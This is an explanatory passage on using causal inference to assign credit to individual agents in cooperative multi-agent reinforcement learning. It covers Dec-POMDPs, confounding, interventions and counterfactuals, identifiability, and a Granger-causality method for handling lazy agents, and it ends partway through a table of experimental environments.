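# Using causal inference to attribute team outcomes to individual agents in multi-agent learning

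## Why a shared reward does not show who earned it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together, and all receive the same reward for what they achieve as a team. For example, each robot in a warehouse team might get one point for every order the team completes, whichever robots carried the goods.

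A shared reward is a single number that does not show which agents helped the team and which hindered it. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to that reward. This problem is causal because contributing to an outcome means making a difference to it, so some researchers have borrowed tools from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

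### The standard model of a team

Most work in the field describes a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of $n$ agents, $S$ is the set of environment states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$. The team reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is a single number that all agents receive for their joint action. $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can make, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and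 the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

At each step, all agents act at once, the environment moves to a new state, each agent gets its own observation, and the team gets its reward. No agent sees the whole state, so each one keeps a history $h_i$ of its past actions and observations and uses a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ to choose its next action based on that history. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected sum of discounted team rewards.

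Credit is hard to assign because $R$ takes the whole joint action as its input and returns one number. The tuple does not specify which part of that number is due to agent $i$, and there may be no such part. If two robots must lift a crate together, the reward for lifting it is not the sum of a separate contribution from each robot.

### Learning from the team reward

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy. The agent keeps a value $Q(h,a)$ for each history and action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. After each step it forms a target $y$ from what it has just seen and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

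$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h',b), \qquad Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(h,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $h'$ is the extended history, $b$ ranges over the actions open to the agent next, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The gap between the new evidence and the old estimate is $y - Q(h,a)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting value of 0, a reward of 1 at the end of an episode raises the value to 0.1, and a second one raises it to 0.19. In a stable environment, the value of a final action ends up close to the average reward that followed it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

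Independent Q-learning gives every agent its own copy of this procedure, with the team reward as $r$, and treats the teammates as part of the environment. Amato works out what such an agent actually learns. At the last step of an episode the formula reduces to

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h}} \hat{P}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{h} \mid h_i,a_i)\, r$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the frequency with which the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and joint history $\mathbf{h}$ occurred on the occasions when agent $i$ chose $a_i$ after $h_i$. So the value of an action includes whatever the teammates happened to be doing at the time.

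Teammates also learn, so those frequencies drift. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) write in *QMIX* that each agent's learning is "confounded by the learning and exploration of others". Suppose a team's success rate climbs from 10% to 90% during training, for reasons that have nothing to do with agent 4. Agent 4 helps mostly in the early episodes, while it still explores a lot, and later mostly stands back. Its table will then show something like 0.1 for helping and 0.9 for standing back, although neither action affected the outcome. The stage of training is a confounder, a variable that affects both an agent's action and the reward, and so makes the two correlate without one causing the other.

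### Lazy agents

*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) illustrates the problem with a shared reward using four agents on a grid. Two of them remove a green square, and all four receive the team reward. An agent that did nothing in that episode then runs the Q-learning update with a positive $r$, which raises its estimated value of doing nothing. It would have received the same reward if it had helped. A lazy agent is one that contributes little but still receives the team reward, and so learns to keep doing little.

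*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier account of lazy agents, with a different mechanism. If two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better striker, the team tends to do worse when the weaker player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice.

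Both cases are called laziness, but they call for different remedies. In the grid, the idle agents get credit for something they did not do, and a correct estimate of their contribution would remove that credit. In the football case, the reward is accurate, because the weaker player's shots really do lower the score at its present level. A perfect causal estimate would also teach the player not to shoot, so it needs to explore more. Causal credit assignment should therefore help much more in the grid case than in the football case.

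Some methods reduce the effect of teammates' noise without identifying causes. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Amato reviews, uses a larger learning rate when the result is better than expected than when it is worse, on the assumption that a disappointing result probably came from a teammate's mistake or exploration. This helps agents stick with good joint actions. But the update treats a teammate's mistake and bad luck in the environment the same way, and it does little to correct a lazy agent, whose unexpected results are mostly good.

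Developers can also give the learning algorithm more information by training the team in a simulator, where the algorithm has access to every agent's history and action and sometimes to the true state. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. This common arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. It supplies the records needed to compare agents, but not a method for comparing them. Learning a value for every joint action would not solve this, because ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, and each value would still belong to the combination rather than to any agent in it.

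### Three agents and one attack

A small example shows why records of play are not enough. Agents 1 and 2 each attack a target with probability 1/2, independently of one another. Agent 3 sees what agent 1 chose and copies it. The team reward is 1 if agents 1 and 2 both attack, and 0 otherwise. (In a Dec-POMDP all agents act at once, so strictly speaking the copying needs a second step, with the reward paid at the end of it. The numbers come out the same.) Four kinds of episode can occur, each with probability 1/4:

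| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks | attacks | attacks | 1 |
| attacks | holds back | attacks | 0 |
| holds back | attacks | holds back | 0 |
| holds back | holds back | holds back | 0 |

Agent 3 attacked in the first two rows, where the average reward is 0.5, and held back in the last two, where the average is 0, so learning that agent 3 attacked should raise a forecast of the reward. Agents 1 and 2 have the same average rewards for attacking and holding back, so ranking the agents by how well their actions predict the reward would produce a three-way tie.

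An intervention, written $do(a)$, sets an action to $a$ by force, whatever the agent would have chosen. Force agent 3 to attack, and agents 1 and 2 still make their own random choices; both attack a quarter of the time, and the expected reward is 0.25. Force agent 3 to hold back and it is again 0.25. Forcing agent 1, on the other hand, moves the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. Writing 1 for attacking and 0 for holding back:

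$$E[R \mid A_3 = 1] = 0.5, \qquad E[R \mid A_3 = 0] = 0$$

$$E[R \mid do(A_3 = 1)] = E[R \mid do(A_3 = 0)] = 0.25$$

$$E[R \mid do(A_1 = 1)] = 0.5, \qquad E[R \mid do(A_1 = 0)] = 0$$

Agent 3 predicts the reward without causing it.

A structural causal model states the reason exactly. Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021), in *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a collection of assignments, each of which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and of random noise, with the noise terms independent of each other. The example needs four:

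$$A_1 := U_1, \qquad A_2 := U_2, \qquad A_3 := A_1, \qquad R := A_1 A_2$$

The noise variables $U_1$ and $U_2$ are fair coin flips with values 0 or 1. As in a computer program, changing the right side of an assignment changes the left side, but not the reverse. An intervention replaces one assignment and keeps the others. So $do(A_3 = 1)$ replaces the third assignment with $A_3 := 1$, and the reward stays the same because $A_3$ does not appear in the assignment for $R$. Observing that $A_3 = 1$ instead selects the episodes in which $U_1 = 1$, which have a higher average reward.

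The confounder in this example is agent 1's action, which drives both agent 3's action and the reward. (Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define confounders in a causal graph more narrowly, as common causes that nobody observed. Agent 1's action would meet that definition too for an analyst who had logged only agent 3 and the reward.) Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the same structure with a farmer's sprinkler. The season influences how long the sprinkler runs and also how much it rains, so finding the sprinkler on is a clue about the weather, and through the weather about how slippery the pavement is. Turning the sprinkler on by hand gives no such clue, because the season no longer has any influence on it. In the attack example the joint distribution is

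$$P(a_1)\,P(a_2)\,P(a_3 \mid a_1)\,P(r \mid a_1,a_2)$$

and intervening on agent 3 deletes the factor $P(a_3 \mid a_1)$ while the rest stay put.

If the reward is instead $R := A_3 A_2$, it depends on agent 3's attack rather than agent 1's. The table above stays the same, because agent 3 always copies agent 1. But forcing agent 3 to attack instead of holding back would now raise the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. No amount of recorded play from this team can distinguish the two models. That requires knowing the game's rules or seeing episodes in which agent 3 does not copy agent 1.

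An intervention describes an average over many episodes, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular episode if one action had been different. To calculate a counterfactual, we infer the noise from the observed episode, replace the action, and run the assignments again. If agent 1 attacked, agent 2 held back and the reward was 0, the noise must have been $U_1 = 1$ and $U_2 = 0$. Setting $A_1 := 0$ leaves the reward at 0, so agent 1's attack made no difference in that episode, even though attacking raises the reward by 0.5 on average. In an episode where agents 1 and 2 both attacked, removing either attack lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Each of the two agents made a difference of 1 when the total reward was only 1, so these differences cannot simply serve as shares of the reward. For agent 3, the difference is 0 in every episode.

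Grimbly and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in arranging three kinds of question as a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. They put reinforcement learning on the second rung because its agents act on their environment. This is true with a qualification, because agent 3 acts in every episode and its record is still misleading. Its action is a response to something that also affects the reward. If agent 3 explores and sometimes ignores what it saw, the average reward in episodes where it saw agent 1 attack is 0.5 whether or not agent 3 attacked. An independent Q-learner would correctly estimate that the two actions have equal value. But it would estimate that value as 0.5 because of work that agents 1 and 2 did, and nothing in the update would push it towards a more useful job if the game offered one.

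### Splitting a value is not explaining it

Much of the field assigns credit by value factorisation, which fits one function $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ per agent so that together they approximate the value of the joint action. Value decomposition networks (VDN; Sunehag and colleagues) add the functions, while QMIX (Rashid and colleagues) combines them through a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. In both methods, if each agent chooses the action that maximises its own function, the resulting joint action has the highest fitted value. But only the combined value has to match the data, so a factorisation can guide the team well and still be wrong about what each agent contributed. Rashid and colleagues accordingly call each $Q_i$ a utility, not an estimate of expected return.

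In the attack example, the best additive approximation to the reward is $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 A_1 + \tfrac12 A_2$. Once agent 3 has seen agent 1's choice, VDN can put the term $\tfrac12 A_1$ in either agent's function and fit the reward equally well, so the fit does not determine the individual functions.

Causal methods for credit assignment try to estimate each agent's contribution to the team reward in different ways. Some test whether an agent's observations are linked to the team reward and withhold the reward from that agent if they find no link. Others treat the team reward as a sum of hidden individual rewards and try to recover them. A third group compares what happened with an alternative. Difference rewards, as Amato explains, give each agent the team reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. The alternative may come from a learned model or from running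 the simulator again. Other methods deal with effects that reach the reward through other agents, or divide credit for an outcome that several agents caused together.

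## What must be known about the environment before an effect can be estimated

If agent 3 always copies agent 1, recorded play looks the same under the reward rules $R := A_1A_2$ and $R := A_3A_2$. The effect of agent 3's action is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines the answer to a causal question as identifiable if it is the same in any two structural causal models that share a causal graph and generate the same distribution of recorded data. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If two models that meet these conditions give different answers, an estimator can still return a number, but part of that number comes from the estimator's design rather than the data.

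The causal graph is one of the assumptions needed to estimate an effect. A developer who knows that agent 3's action has no route to the reward can leave out the arrow from $A_3$ to $R$, and the effect is then zero without any calculation. If the graph has arrows to the reward from both $A_1$ and $A_3$, both rules remain possible. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) therefore places the knowledge a causal graph contains in its missing arrows.

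### Averaging over the confounders

The basic tool for getting an effect out of recorded play is the adjustment formula. For a set of recorded variables $L$ with values $l$, it is

$$E[R \mid do(a)] = \sum_l P(l)\,E[R \mid a,l]$$

To apply it, sort the episodes into groups with the same $l$. In each group, average the reward over the episodes in which the agent chose $a$. Then average across the groups, giving each group the weight it has in the whole record. The ordinary average reward after $a$ is almost the same sum:

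$$E[R \mid a] = \sum_l P(l \mid a)\,E[R \mid a,l]$$

The ordinary and adjusted averages differ only in their weights. The ordinary average weights each situation by how often it occurred together with $a$, while the adjusted average weights it by how often it occurred overall. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this adjustment, under the name of direct standardisation, to epidemiology in 1844.

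Changing the weights can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug in which 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones do. Doctors in the model give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and all of those patients happen to have a natural resistance to the disease. Splitting the patients by blood pressure gives a different picture:

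| Blood pressure | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

The drug looks so good because patients with high blood pressure make up 74% of the treated but only 3% of the untreated. If each blood-pressure group is weighted by its share of the population, survival would be $0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.016 \approx 0.25$ if everyone took the drug and $0.2375 \times 0.7 + 0.7625 \times 0.307 \approx 0.40$ if nobody did. The doctors in this model choose well whom to treat, but treating everybody would be a mistake. Similarly, in a team, an agent's action will look more effective in the log than it is if the agent acts only when circumstances already favour success, and less effective than it is if the agent acts only when the team is in trouble.

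The formula rests on three conditions. Consistency means that forcing an action has the same result as the agent's choosing it. Ignorability means that, within each group, the agent's choice is unrelated to how well the episode would have gone under either action. Overlap means that, in each group, the agent has some chance of taking every action being compared. An analyst can detect a lack of overlap from a log but cannot confirm ignorability, because it concerns the results of actions that the agent did not take. Kaddour and colleagues warn that many causal assumptions are likewise untestable.

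### What the log has to contain

If every variable in the graph is recorded, adjusting for the direct causes of an action is enough to estimate its effect, as Wang and colleagues explain. The developers of artificial agents know these causes because they wrote the policies. In a Dec-POMDP, the direct causes of agent $i$'s action are its own history $h_i$ and the version of its policy in use at the time. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a simpler model in which every agent sees the whole state and reacts to nothing else, so adjusting for the state is enough.

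The most useful log contains the full state, every agent's history and all the policies. Adjusting for all of these gives the effect of an action in one exact situation, and the policies give the probability of each action, so overlap can be checked rather than guessed. The state alone may not be enough if the agents have memory. For example, a signal that agents 1 and 2 both heard ten steps ago can still influence both of their actions now, even if it left no trace in the state.

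If the log contains only local observations, what can be estimated depends on which ones. With agent $i$'s complete history, the average effect of its action is still identifiable, because its policy chose the action using only that history. But this effect is averaged over everything the agent could not see. Suppose a door opens only when agent 1 presses a button while agent 2 stands on a plate behind a wall, and agent 2 is there half the time. Pressing the button makes a difference of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest. Estimated from agent 1's history, the effect is always 0.5, so agent 1 gets the same credit whether or not the press opened the door.

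If the log omits something that the agent reacted to, even the sign of an effect can be unidentifiable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves this with an example in which a hidden fair coin $Z$ determines the action, so $A = Z$, and the observed reward is always 1. The log never includes the reward that action 0 would bring when $Z = 1$, or that action 1 would bring when $Z = 0$. The log is the same whether these missing rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, which makes action 1 better by 1/2 on average, or 1 and 0, which makes it worse by 1/2.

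When an agent explores by picking its action at random, only the random draw determines the action, so there are no confounders, hidden or observed. If the log marks these steps, they form a small randomised experiment, and comparing average outcomes across actions estimates the effect. This method leaves the rest of the data unused.

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Wang and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that the action affects. If agent 1's signal works by getting agent 2 to attack, a comparison restricted to episodes in which agent 2 attacked will make the signal look worthless. Such a restriction can also create a correlation between independent choices. In the attack example, agents 1 and 2 choose independently, but in every failed episode where agent 1 attacked, agent 2 held back.

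### Overlap in the attack example

Suppose that in 10% of episodes, agent 3 now does the opposite of what it saw. The table shows the average reward under each of the two rules that could not be told apart when agent 3 always copied.

| Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Share of episodes | Average reward if $R := A_1A_2$ | Average reward if $R := A_3A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attacks | attacks | 45% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
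| attacks | holds back | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| holds back | attacks | 5% | 0 | 0.5 |
| holds back | holds back | 45% | 0 | 0 |

When only agent 1's attack affects the outcome, the raw averages still make agent 3 look important, because the average is 0.45 when agent 3 attacks and 0.05 when it holds back. Comparing agent 3's actions within each value of agent 1's action removes the gap. The average is 0.5 in both rows where agent 1 attacked and 0 in both rows where it did not. The adjustment formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.25$ for either action of agent 3, so agent 3's effect is zero.

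Only the middle rows distinguish the two rules. With perfect copying, those rows contain no episodes, so the average that the formula requires is undefined. A neural network trained on the log would still extrapolate values for those rows, and its output would not show that they were extrapolated rather than measured.

Overlap is also a matter of degree. In 1,000 episodes with 10% deviation, about 50 fall in the row where agent 1 attacks and agent 3 holds back, so the average reward there has a standard error of about 0.07. With 1% deviation, there are about 5 such episodes and the standard error is 0.22, which is large compared with the difference of 0.5 between the two rules. Agents usually explore less as training goes on, so there are fewer deviations to analyze by the time the policies are worth studying. Joint deviations are even rarer. If two agents each deviate independently in 10%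 of episodes, they deviate together in only 1%.

### Teammates that learn

The effect of an attack by agent 1 depends on how often agent 2 attacks. If agent 2 attacks with probability $p$, forcing agent 1 to attack instead of holding back raises the expected reward by $p$. The effect was 0.5 in the original example only because agent 2 attacked with probability 0.5.

The general reason is visible in the probability of an episode. In the model where every agent sees the state, let $\tau$ be an episode in which agent $i$ takes action $a$ at step $t$, and let $\sigma$ be the distribution of the starting state. Then

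$$P(\tau \mid do(A_{i,t}=a)) = \sigma(s_0)\prod_k T(s_{k+1} \mid s_k,\mathbf{a}_k)\prod_{(j,k)\neq(i,t)} \pi_j(a_{j,k} \mid s_k)$$

The intervention removes only the factor for agent $i$'s choice at step $t$. All other policy factors stay, including those for the teammates' later responses and agent $i$'s own later choices. The effect therefore depends on the policies as well as the environment, and it changes when training changes the policies.

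Pooling data from different stages of training can bias the estimate of an agent's effect. Suppose a team earns a reward of 1 only when agents 1 and 2 both attack. Half the log comes from an early stage, when each agent independently attacks in 10% of episodes, and half from a late stage, when each attacks in 90%. The true effect of agent 1's attack is then 0.1 early and 0.9 late. In the pooled log, the average reward is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ after an attack by agent 1 and 0 otherwise, because 90% of its attacks come from the late stage. Adjusting for the stage lowers the estimate to 0.5, which is the correct average effect over the log but not the effect at either stage.

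Small errors in the assumed behavior of teammates may be tolerable. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this with six simulated agents that move through a network of nodes and try to end up evenly spread. Each agent takes random actions at a fixed rate, between 5% and 30%. The researchers distorted these rates and recomputed how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. When the rates were off by at most 5 percentage points, the estimates were reasonably accurate, especially where the true value was low, but policies can change much more than that during training.

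The transition function $T$ and the reward function $R$ do not change when the agents learn. An estimator that learns $T$ and $R$ can therefore recompute effects for the agents' current policies, whereas a stored effect can become outdated as those policies change.

### One agent's action, everyone's reward

Textbook causal inference deals with separate units. A patient either gets a drug or does not, and so has two potential outcomes. This setup requires the stable unit treatment value assumption, which is that a treatment comes in only one version and that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. A violation of the second condition is called interference. Wang and colleagues give the example of vaccines, where a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

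Interference is normal in a team because each agent's action is meant to affect a reward that all of them receive. The reward if agent 1 attacks is undefined until we specify what agent 2 does. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 potential rewards, one for each combination of actions, compared with two potential outcomes for a patient who either gets a treatment or doesn't.

The usual way to handle interference between agents is to treat the whole episode as the unit and the joint action as the treatment, so that each joint action has its own potential reward. But a single agent's effect then depends on what the others are assumed to do. For example, agent 1's attack might raise the team's reward by 0.5 if agent 2 behaves as usual, by 1 if agent 2 must attack, and by 0 if agent 2 must hold back. All three are legitimate effects of the same action, so a claim about an agent's contribution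 is incomplete unless it states what the other agents are assumed to do.

While the agents are learning, episodes are not fully separate units. For example, a lucky attack in episode 50 changes the policies used in episode 51. Freezing the policies while collecting data removes this link.

Each condition being compared must also have a single version. "Agent 1 does not help" could mean that the agent stands still, walks away or is absent from the game. A robot standing still in a narrow corridor blocks its teammates, so comparing its actual behavior with standing still can give it different credit than comparing it with being absent.

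### A coin that experiments cannot settle

An experimenter who can force any action as often as desired can identify every average effect, but still cannot determine from these experiments alone what would have happened in a particular episode.

Wang and colleagues use the example of a bet that pays \$10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip. Guessing heads instead of tails makes no difference on average, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won \$10,000 by guessing tails. We can work out this individual effect only because we know how the guess and the coin flip together determine the payment.

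Now hide the rule. An agent chooses action 0 or 1 and receives a reward of 0 or 1, with a hidden fair coin $U$ involved somehow. Two possible rules are

$$\text{lottery: } R := U \qquad\qquad \text{guessing game: } R := \begin{cases} U & \text{if } A = 0\\ 1-U & \text{if } A = 1\end{cases}$$

In the lottery, the reward is the value of a fair coin, 0 or 1, whichever action the agent takes. In the guessing game, the reward is the coin's value if the action is 0 and the opposite value if the action is 1. Under both rules, the reward is 1 half of the time whichever action is forced, so no experiment that records only actions and rewards can tell the rules apart.

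Suppose the agent took action 1 and got a reward of 1. In the lottery, the coin must have been 1, so action 0 would also have earned a reward of 1, and action 1 deserves no credit. In the guessing game, the coin must have been 0, so action 0 would have earned nothing, and action 1 deserves all the credit. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the same pair of models with a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have survived without the treatment.

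*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem by counting the unknowns. In any one episode, only four rules can link a binary action to a binary reward: always 0, always 1, copy the action, or reverse it. Their probabilities sum to 1, so three of them are free to vary. Experiments measure only two numbers, the success rates after each action. The lottery is an equal mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", and the guessing game is an equal mixture of "copy" and "reverse", so both give success rates of one half.

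Experiments limit the possible answers. If the success rate is 0.1 after action 0 and 0.9 after action 1, the "copy" rule (success after action 1, failure after action 0) must have a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. After a success with action 1, the probability that the action was necessary is then between 0.89 and 1. If both success rates are 0.5, this probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Counterfactual credit is therefore most uncertain where chance plays a large part and the action makes little difference on average.

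The problem in the coin example is common. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, experimental data are not enough to answer some counterfactual questions. There are exceptions, such as a reward that equals the action. More generally, if the reward depends only on the recorded state and the joint action, with no noise, the counterfactual reward at that step equals the reward an experiment would produce. This is why the counterfactuals in the attack example were easy to work out.

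Where noise remains, estimating an effect requires either an assumption about how the noise acts, such as the one Triantafyllou and colleagues use for effects that pass through other agents, or a convention. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which presents a method for single agents, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat the noise after different actions as independent, so changing an action means drawing a new result. They state that this restricts only the choice of causal model, not the environment. In the coin example, this convention gives the action a credit of one half, a third answer that fits the same experiments.

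In the guessing game, action 1 gets a credit of 1 after a success and −1 after a failure, which averages to zero. The average is also zero in the lottery and the independent-noise model. The disagreement between these models therefore matters for a method that assigns credit or blame for a single episode, but not for a learner that only needs to know which action is better on average.

### Kinds of structural knowledge

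Zeng and colleagues divide causal reinforcement learning into methods that are given the causal structure and methods that have to learn it. Learning the structure requires further assumptions. A common one is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the graph and not a coincidence. If agent 3 copies agent 1 perfectly, faithfulness is violated, because once agent 3's action is known, agent 1's action gives no further information about the reward, even if it is the real cause.

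The problem is much more tractable when the causal graph is known. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* gives a complete account of which effects can be computed from recorded data and which counterfactuals can be computed from experiments, along with algorithms for computing them. Developers can often write part of the graph by hand, for instance as a rule about which observations are relevant to the reward. Some team models already include a graph. Factored Dec-POMDPs, for example, split the state into variables and exploit the dependencies between them. Grimbly and colleagues note that these models support reasoning about interventions but not about counterfactuals.

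Other estimators rely on different knowledge, such as the game's rules or the ability to restore a recorded state:

| Knowledge available | What it makes identifiable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Which variables to adjust for, and so average effects where those variables are on record and overlap holds; also zero effects, where no chain of arrows leads from the action to the reward | Most counterfactuals; effects of actions that never occur in the data |
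| Reward function | The expected immediate reward of any joint action in a recorded state, including combinations that the team never tried | Effects that arrive later, through the state or through teammates' responses |
| Resettable simulator | The average effect of any action from a restored state, for stated policies and a stated way of drawing the noise (Zhang); single-episode counterfactuals within the simulator if it can also replay the same random draws | Any difference between the simulator and the real environment |
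| Additive form (the team reward is a sum of one term per agent) | Differences between an agent's actions within its own term, if the agents' actions vary enough independently of one another | The constant part of each term; credit for joint effects, as when two agents must attack together |
| Full state logs, with all histories and policies | The average effect of any action that the agent sometimes took in the situation, for the policies in the log | Untried actions, later policies, and counterfactuals where noise remains |

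## Giving credit according to what an agent observed

A developer who knows a game well can often tell which agents had nothing to do with a reward, because they were nowhere near the event that produced it. Independent Causal Learning (ICL), which Pina and colleagues propose to address the problem of lazy agents, turns this knowledge into a rule. When a team reward arrives, each agent checks its latest observation and ignores the reward if the observation has no link to it. The method is based on Granger causality, a predictive relation in which the past of one time series helps to forecast another.

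### Granger causality

In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for whether a series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$. The test compares two forecasts of the next value of $Y$, one from the past of $Y$ alone and one from the pasts of both series. If the second forecast has smaller errors, $X$ Granger-causes $Y$.

The classical version uses a linear model. *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* (2017) writes it as

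$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} x_{t-k} + e_t$$

where $x_t$ lists the values of all the series at time $t$, $K$ is the number of past steps in the model, and $e_t$ is noise with mean zero. The entry $A^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the weight that series $j$, as it stood $k$ steps ago, has in the forecast of series $i$. Series $j$ does not Granger-cause series $i$ exactly when this weight is zero for every $k$.

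Weights estimated from real data are almost never exactly zero, so analysts compare a full model with a reduced one that leaves out the past of $X$. Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, gives the usual statistic:

$$F = \frac{D_0 - D_1}{D_1}\cdot\frac{n-m}{q}$$

$D_0$ and $D_1$ are the sums of squared forecast errors for the reduced and full models, and $n$ is the number of data points. The full model has $m$ parameters, $q$ more than the reduced one. A large $F$ means the forecast improved by more than chance would normally explain.

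A linear model can miss a link completely. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 when exactly one of them stays behind to guard a door, and each stays with probability 1/2. The two choices together determine the reward, but the best linear model gives both a weight of zero. *Neural Granger Causality* (2018) therefore replaces the weights with an arbitrary function $g_i$ that takes the pasts of all the series and forecasts series $i$. Series $j$ is non-causal for series $i$ if changing the past of $j$ never changes the output of $g_i$.

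Pina and colleagues apply this definition to an episode of play. The observations $o_1,\dots,o_N$ of the $N$ agents and the team reward $r$ make $N+1$ time series, and a function $g_r$ forecasts the reward. Agent $i$'s observations Granger-cause the reward if

$$\exists\, o_i'^{\le t} \neq o_i^{\le t}:\quad g_r(o_1^{\le t},\dots,o_i'^{\le t},\dots,o_N^{\le t},r) \neq g_r(o_1^{\le t},\dots,o_i^{\le t},\dots,o_N^{\le t},r)$$

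In words, some change to what agent $i$ had seen would change the forecast.

Credit assignment needs a stronger relation than this, as the copying agent from the attack example shows. Agent 3 copies agent 1, and the team scores when agents 1 and 2 both attack. Suppose the log contains only agent 3's action and the reward. Without agent 3's action, the best forecast is always 0.25, and the variance of its error is 0.1875. With agent 3's action, the forecast is 0.5 or 0, and the variance falls to 0.125. In a typical sample of 100 episodes, $F$ would be about 49, and anything above 4 is significant at the usual 5% level. Agent 3 passes the test easily, although forcing it to attack would not change the reward. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns more generally that if a third process drives two others, one of them can pass the test even though manipulating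 it would leave the other unchanged.

Adding agent 1's action to both models removes the false link, but adding agent 3's action also removes agent 1's true link, because the copying is perfect. Adedayo proposes accepting a link only if it appears in both the pairwise test and the test that includes all the other series. Under that rule, only agent 2 would receive credit here.

Testing observations instead of actions makes this problem worse. Agent 3 sees what agent 1 chose, so agent 3's observations would predict the reward even if agent 3 could not act.

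### The causality factor

ICL gives each agent a causality factor $c_i$, a number that switches the team reward on or off for that agent. It is 1 if $o_i$ causes $r$ and 0 otherwise. The agent multiplies the reward by this factor in its Q-learning update:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\left[c_i\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b)\right]$$

When $c_i = 1$, this is the ordinary update of an independent Q-learner. When $c_i = 0$, the agent learns as if the step's reward were 0, but the update still includes its estimate of future rewards. Suppose an agent idles in a corner while its teammates end the episode with a capture that gives a reward of 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting value of 0, an ordinary learner would raise its value for idling to 0.5, while the ICL agent would leave it at 0.

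The definition that motivates this factor describes a whole series, but the factor has to change from one step to the next. In a hunting game, any agent might take part in some capture, so forecasting the reward depends on every agent's observations. Taken literally, the definition would give every agent a factor of 1 at every step, and ICL would have no effect. To give a 0 to agents that took no part in a particular capture, Pina and colleagues need a different criterion, which they write by hand for each game.

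### Four hand-written rules

The experiments test the method in two grid worlds and on two maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the scripted opponent of the video game StarCraft II.

| Environment | How the team earns a reward | When $c_i = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey (4 agents, 2 moving prey, 14 × 14 grid) | At least two agents catch a prey at the same moment; each agent gets +5 | The reward is positive, and agent $i$ had a prey in view one step earlier |
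| Lumberjacks (4 agents, 8 × 8 grid) | A tree of level $l$ falls when $l$ agents stand in its cell together; each agent gets +5 | The reward is positive, and one step earlier agent $i$ had a tree in view and could see at least as many agents (counting itself) as the level of some tree in view |
| StarCraft 3m (3 against 3) | Damage to enemies, plus a bonus for winning | The reward is positive, and agent $i$ had an enemy within sight range just before the hit |
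| StarCraft 5m (5 against 5) | As in 3m | As in 3m |

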